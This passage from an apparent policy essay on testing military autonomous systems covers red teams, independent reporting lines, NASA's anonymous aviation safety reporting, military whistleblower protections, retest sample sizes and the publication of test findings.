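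This advice makes sense for a manager who wants value for money, since a red team that everyone ignores is a waste. But it excludes the programmes whose managers least want to hear bad news, and some of those need a red team most. The handbook also warns that a challenge nobody takes seriously can increase confidence in a flawed plan, because the plan appears to have survived a test. For dangerous systems, someone outside the programme should be able to order a red-team attack and receive the results.

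The handbook recommends a team of four to eight people, ideally six, that mixes specialists with intelligent outsiders who don't know the subject. It also recommends forming a new team for each project where possible. That suits the teams' main purpose, criticising plans and decisions, but a team that attacks autonomy software also needs equipment and knowledge of which attacks worked in earlier trials. A small permanent core would keep the equipment and knowledge, and different outsiders would join it for each trial.

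A second reporting line gives such a team another place to send its findings. The American test office has one by law, and Britain set up a lighter version. According to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gave independent advice directly to the defence secretary. Such an office can get a warning past a programme manager, but the minister can still ignore it.

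For the four sailors in the May 2025 exercise, a second reporting line could have meant sending their report to the Navy's test agency on the same day as to their own commanders. Sending the extra copy would take almost no effort, but resentment is a harder problem. The handbook warns that planners may mistrust an outside team and that an unscrupulous user may use one for “hatchet jobs”. A rival branch could use a second reporting line in the same way. The programme office should therefore be able to attach a reply to a finding, but not edit it.

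A reporting line is independent only if the office being criticised does not write the testers' promotion reports or pay for their travel, equipment and range time. An organisation chart can show a separate line even when the money still comes from the programme.

### Reports without names

Civil aviation has a well-tested way of collecting voluntary reports of failures. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system then existed for warning anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Units that operate the same drone under different commands also risk repeating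 a failure that another unit has already seen.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, paid for the new Aviation Safety Reporting System but asked NASA to run it. The FAA realised that people would be reluctant to trust a system run by an agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

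According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the sender to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the sender's name, as proof that they filed the report, and destroys the original. A version without identifying details may go into a public database. If the report describes a hazard, analysts can alert whoever can correct it.

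Senders also get limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the sender or suspend their licence if the violation was accidental and their first in five years, and they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued over 8,150 alerts. From 2014 to 2023 it received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, roughly one for every 600 reports. NASA has no power to correct the problems, so it relies on others to act on its alerts. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

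These figures are strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes when doing so is easy and reasonably safe. They do not show how many accidents the system has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable. They also cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because reporting is voluntary and the promise of leniency attracts some kinds of reports more than others.

A military version of the airline reporting system would need changes. There are enough airline pilots that removing a name from a report can hide who wrote it, but this would not protect anyone who reported that a drone boat had to be towed if only three people had been at the dock. An armed force could pool reports from several services and delay publication until readers could no longer connect them to a particular day. It would also have to separate the witness's identity from the machine's logs, so that it could destroy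 the record of identity and keep the logs. Most of this could happen on a classified network, and the service could still alert every unit with the same equipment.

The FAA's leniency does not cover accidents, but when the US armed forces hold a safety investigation to find an accident's cause, they can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline or sue them. For serious crashes, the Air Force normally holds a separate legal investigation to gather evidence that courts and commanders can use, and publishes the report.

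Keeping the promise can deny people information they need. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold confidential witness statements sought by companies that an injured pilot was suing over ejection equipment. Applied too broadly, the same secrecy could prevent other units or manufacturers from learning about a drone's fault. The privilege should therefore cover what witnesses said and what investigators concluded from it, but leave the logs, software version and basic sequence of events available to anyone with the right clearance. Armed forces could make the same promise after a near miss in an exercise, when nobody is hurt and the damage is too small to require a full inquiry.

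### What whistleblower law can protect

Some people who report under their own names will suffer for it. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 protects American service members from reprisal for reporting wrongdoing, and they can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general or their own service's, as GAO explains. It is also illegal to restrict them from lawfully contacting Congress or an inspector general.

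The Pentagon's inspector general closed nine reprisal investigations between April and September 2025 and substantiated one, against the contractor Honeywell (DoD OIG, 2026). It also closed four investigations into restricted communication and substantiated two. In one, an Air Force colonel's words and dismissive manner would have discouraged a reasonable officer from continuing to write to Congress. In the other, a Navy captain ordered a lieutenant commander not to communicate with "other entities" about certain matters, without exempting Congress or inspectors general.

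A substantiated complaint does not always lead to a penalty. Action on all three cases was still pending, and in an older case from the Georgia Army National Guard, the Army had decided not to act against the person responsible. The inspector general continued to uphold some complaints. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025) reported in December that a reserve colonel had lost a support role at the Army War College in reprisal for contacting members of Congress.

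Reprisal is hard to prove when a commander can give several reasons for a poor assignment, so the eight in nine complainants who fail may still be telling the truth. The one-in-nine success rate covers only complaints that reached a full investigation. In the 2021 fiscal year the office received 1,680 complaints of reprisal or restriction, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*, so investigators probably screen out most of them. An unknown share of the screened-out complaints deserved to fail.

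Smithberger, a critic of the system, gave Congress an older and even lower count in *Testimony of POGO's Mandy Smithberger*: the office had upheld only 7 of more than 1,300 complaints from civilians and contractors. She also objected to its practice of closing cases after ten days if the complainant had not supplied further information.

Slow investigations weaken the protection further. GAO (2015) found that cases closed in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 took an average of 526 days, against a requirement of 180. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) found that about 85% of the inspector general's investigations into reprisal and senior officials' misconduct missed their deadlines. A promotion board could easily meet before an officer's complaint was settled.

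On 30 September 2025, Hegseth ordered changes to how inspectors general handle complaints. They would have seven days to judge whether a complaint was credible and would dismiss it if it was not, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul, Sparks Oversight Alarm*. Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reported that the order also told them to identify complainants instead of letting them stay anonymous. Reuters added that offices would have to track repeat complainants.

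Faster screening has some justification. Some current and former officials told Reuters that service members use complaints to settle scores, and an innocent officer can wait a long time to be cleared. But seven days is very short for a technical warning if a contractor holds the logs that would support it. Ending anonymity would also remove a productive source of complaints. In fiscal year 2019, 46% of the hotline cases that led to substantiated findings came from anonymous complainants.

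Whistleblower law is a poor fit for most exercise findings anyway. It protects reports of wrongdoing and serious danger, which probably includes the four sailors' warning about loss of life. It less clearly covers a technician who writes that a drone misidentifies buoys on a tenth of its runs. Most such findings need a channel for reporting them as ordinary work, with whistleblower law as a last resort for people whose commanders punish them for using that channel.

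### Answering, retesting and publishing

Findings that reach officials intact still need a response. For each serious finding, a named official could have 30 days to accept it and plan a fix, accept the risk, or reject the finding with evidence. Testers should decide which findings are serious, since the programme office could otherwise avoid responding by downgrading them. An official who accepts a risk should be responsible for the people exposed to it.

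The Army's 1989 friendly-fire plan assigned every task but still stalled, which shows why somebody has to track whether the work gets done. GAO's list of open recommendations is a useful model, although it cannot make an agency act. The handbook's requirement that sponsors act on a red team's findings has the same weakness, since it sets no deadline or penalty.

A retest also has to be large enough. If a fault appeared on one run in ten, a single clean run afterwards proves almost nothing, because nine runs in ten would be clean even if the repair had no effect. Testers need 29 clean runs in a row, in the conditions that caused the fault, to bring the chance of getting that result without a working repair below 5%. They need far fewer when they know the exact trigger and can reproduce the fault every time, which is another reason to keep good logs.

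The last safeguard is a short unclassified summary. It could give the system and software version, the number of runs, the general conditions, and the number of serious findings that remain unanswered, without explaining how to cause a failure. In February 2026 the inspector general finished an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, a military AI system. DoD OIG (2026) listed the report by title and said it was classified, with no redacted version available. There may have been good reasons to withhold every finding, but publishing the number of recommendations and how many were unanswered would probably have revealed little to an enemy.

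Publication dates need protection too. Inspectors general must send their half-yearly reports to the head of their agency by 30 April and 31 October. The agency head then has 30 days to pass them to Congress and 60 more to publish them. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* points out that when a report appears late, the public can't tell whether the inspectors were slow or the agency's leaders held it back. Recording the date of each handover would show who caused the delay. Officials could also make release automatic unless someone senior objects in writing, with a reason that Congress can read.

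### Delay, harsh tests and missing expertise

Some of these measures would slow the delivery of weapons, as critics of independent testing argue. At six runs a day, increasing a trial from 30 runs to 59 adds about five days, and reaching 299 would take about ten working weeks. Setting criteria, copying logs and recording limits take much less time. But where unrealistic plans caused the delay, as GAO found, removing the test would only hide the problem until troops had the weapon.

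An armed force at war may reasonably decide that it cannot wait even five days. It can then issue the boats with a written list of the tests they have not passed and an end date for the exemption. Crews would at least know where to be careful, and the programme office would still have to complete the missing runs.

The complaint that harsh tests kill useful systems is partly right. If a boat had to complete 59 runs without a failure, a good boat that fails only 1% of the time would be rejected in 45% of trials. Testers can reject fewer good boats without lowering the standard if they add 34 runs and allow one failure in the total of 93. This gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and it raises the good boat's chance of passing from 55% to 76%.

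A test result also need not decide a purchase by itself. A boat that loses its way under heavy jamming may still be worth buying for harbour patrols, or for work in a minefield where the alternative is to send sailors. Testers should report how often a system failed and in what conditions, and leave commanders to decide whether that is acceptable for a particular mission. Managers have less reason to fight a finding if it limits how troops use a system instead of ending the programme.

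The lack of expertise is harder to address. Officials in several services told GAO that they struggle to recruit and keep people with digital skills because private companies pay more. The handbook lists a perceived lack of expertise as a weakness of external red teams, and programme offices will use that perception to dismiss findings. Contractors' engineers often know the software best, but the training slides list independence as the first reason developers cannot act as their own red team.

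Independent testers could choose the conditions, run the trial, keep the logs and score the results. The contractor's engineers would help diagnose each failure, and a specialist from a university or research centre would check their explanation against the data. Finding a failure often takes less expertise than explaining it, as the Marines with the cardboard box showed. Programmes could also make the testers' job easier by building in automatic tests and data reporting from the start, as the Defense Science Board recommended in 2024.
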